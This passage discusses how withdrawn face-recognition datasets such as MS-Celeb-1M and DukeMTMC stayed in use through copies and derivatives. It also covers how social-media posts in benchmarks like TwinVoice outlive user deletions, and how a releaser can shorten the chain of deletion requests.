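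### Withdrawn face datasets that stayed in use

Peng and colleagues provide the best evidence on what withdrawal achieves. They analysed 946 papers citing three face and person recognition datasets or material derived from them. The creators had withdrawn two of the three, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, in 2019. DukeMTMC held footage from eight cameras on Duke University's campus.

| In 2021 | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
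|---|---|---|
| Original files | On two public archives | None found |
| Derived datasets with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Repositories with trained models | 20 | None found |
| Papers from 2020 using the data, in a 20% sample | 54 | 73 |

The estimates from the sample are roughly 270 and 370 papers in 2020 alone. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, separately counts at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its removal, many of them at leading conferences.

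Poor communication was part of the reason researchers kept using the datasets after they were withdrawn. Microsoft said it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because the research challenge was over. A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking ethics board guidelines, but not through any official channel. Neither team clearly told researchers to stop using the data. Microsoft's licence had forbidden redistribution, but the licence disappeared with the website, so later users who broke this rule could not read it.

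Use of a withdrawn dataset may decline over time. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning (2023)* found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 Peng and colleagues had found. The later search used Google and could easily have missed some projects, so the real drop may be smaller. Small, sensitive datasets can also persist. Kayser-Bril's *Face recognition data set of trans people still available online* reports that about 10,000 images of 38 people, taken from YouTube videos about their hormone therapy, were still available years after their supposed removal.

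*Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how researchers build and use datasets, concludes that keeping control of data after an open release is nearly impossible unless an institutional repository supervises it closely. Withdrawal still helps because it removes the easiest source and lets careful researchers know to stop using the data, but a releaser shouldn't rely on it to fix a bad decision to release.

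### How posts travel between datasets

Much of the continued use came through derived datasets, which reuse or extend an existing one. Peng and colleagues examined 41 derivatives, including models, of the three datasets they studied. Of the derivatives, 21 made a new application possible, and seven added labels, including gender, race and "attractiveness". Someone could similarly use an LLM to label each user's religion or sexuality in a user-level benchmark.

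Du and colleagues took TwinVoice's microblog posts from PChatbot, an older collection from the Chinese platform Weibo, and its Telegram messages from a corpus that the archive Pushshift released in 2020. If a Telegram user deletes a message today, it disappears from the channel, but any copy in Pushshift's snapshot or TwinVoice remains. To have those copies removed, the user would have to know about both datasets and contact each team.

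The selection may also have made the data more revealing. Du and colleagues started with 438,975 Telegram messages from very active users and kept 6,150 (1.4%). One of their filters favoured messages with unusual words, which suits a test of individual style but also makes a person easier to recognise. They then combined each user's messages across several channels.

Du and colleagues plan to update TwinVoice every year, mainly to replace items that models may have seen in training and to add languages. They don't mention checking whether the source messages still exist, but each update would be a good time to do that and remove any that don't, provided that the older collections kept the message IDs.

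Even willing teams will lose some deletion requests. If each team in a chain of three acts on 80% of the requests it receives and passes those on, only about half reach the last dataset (0.8³ = 51%). A releaser can shorten the chain by forbidding derived datasets that contain posts and letting other teams publish only their labels and the matching item numbers. Anyone who wants the text must then get the releaser's current version, which excludes posts that users have had removed.
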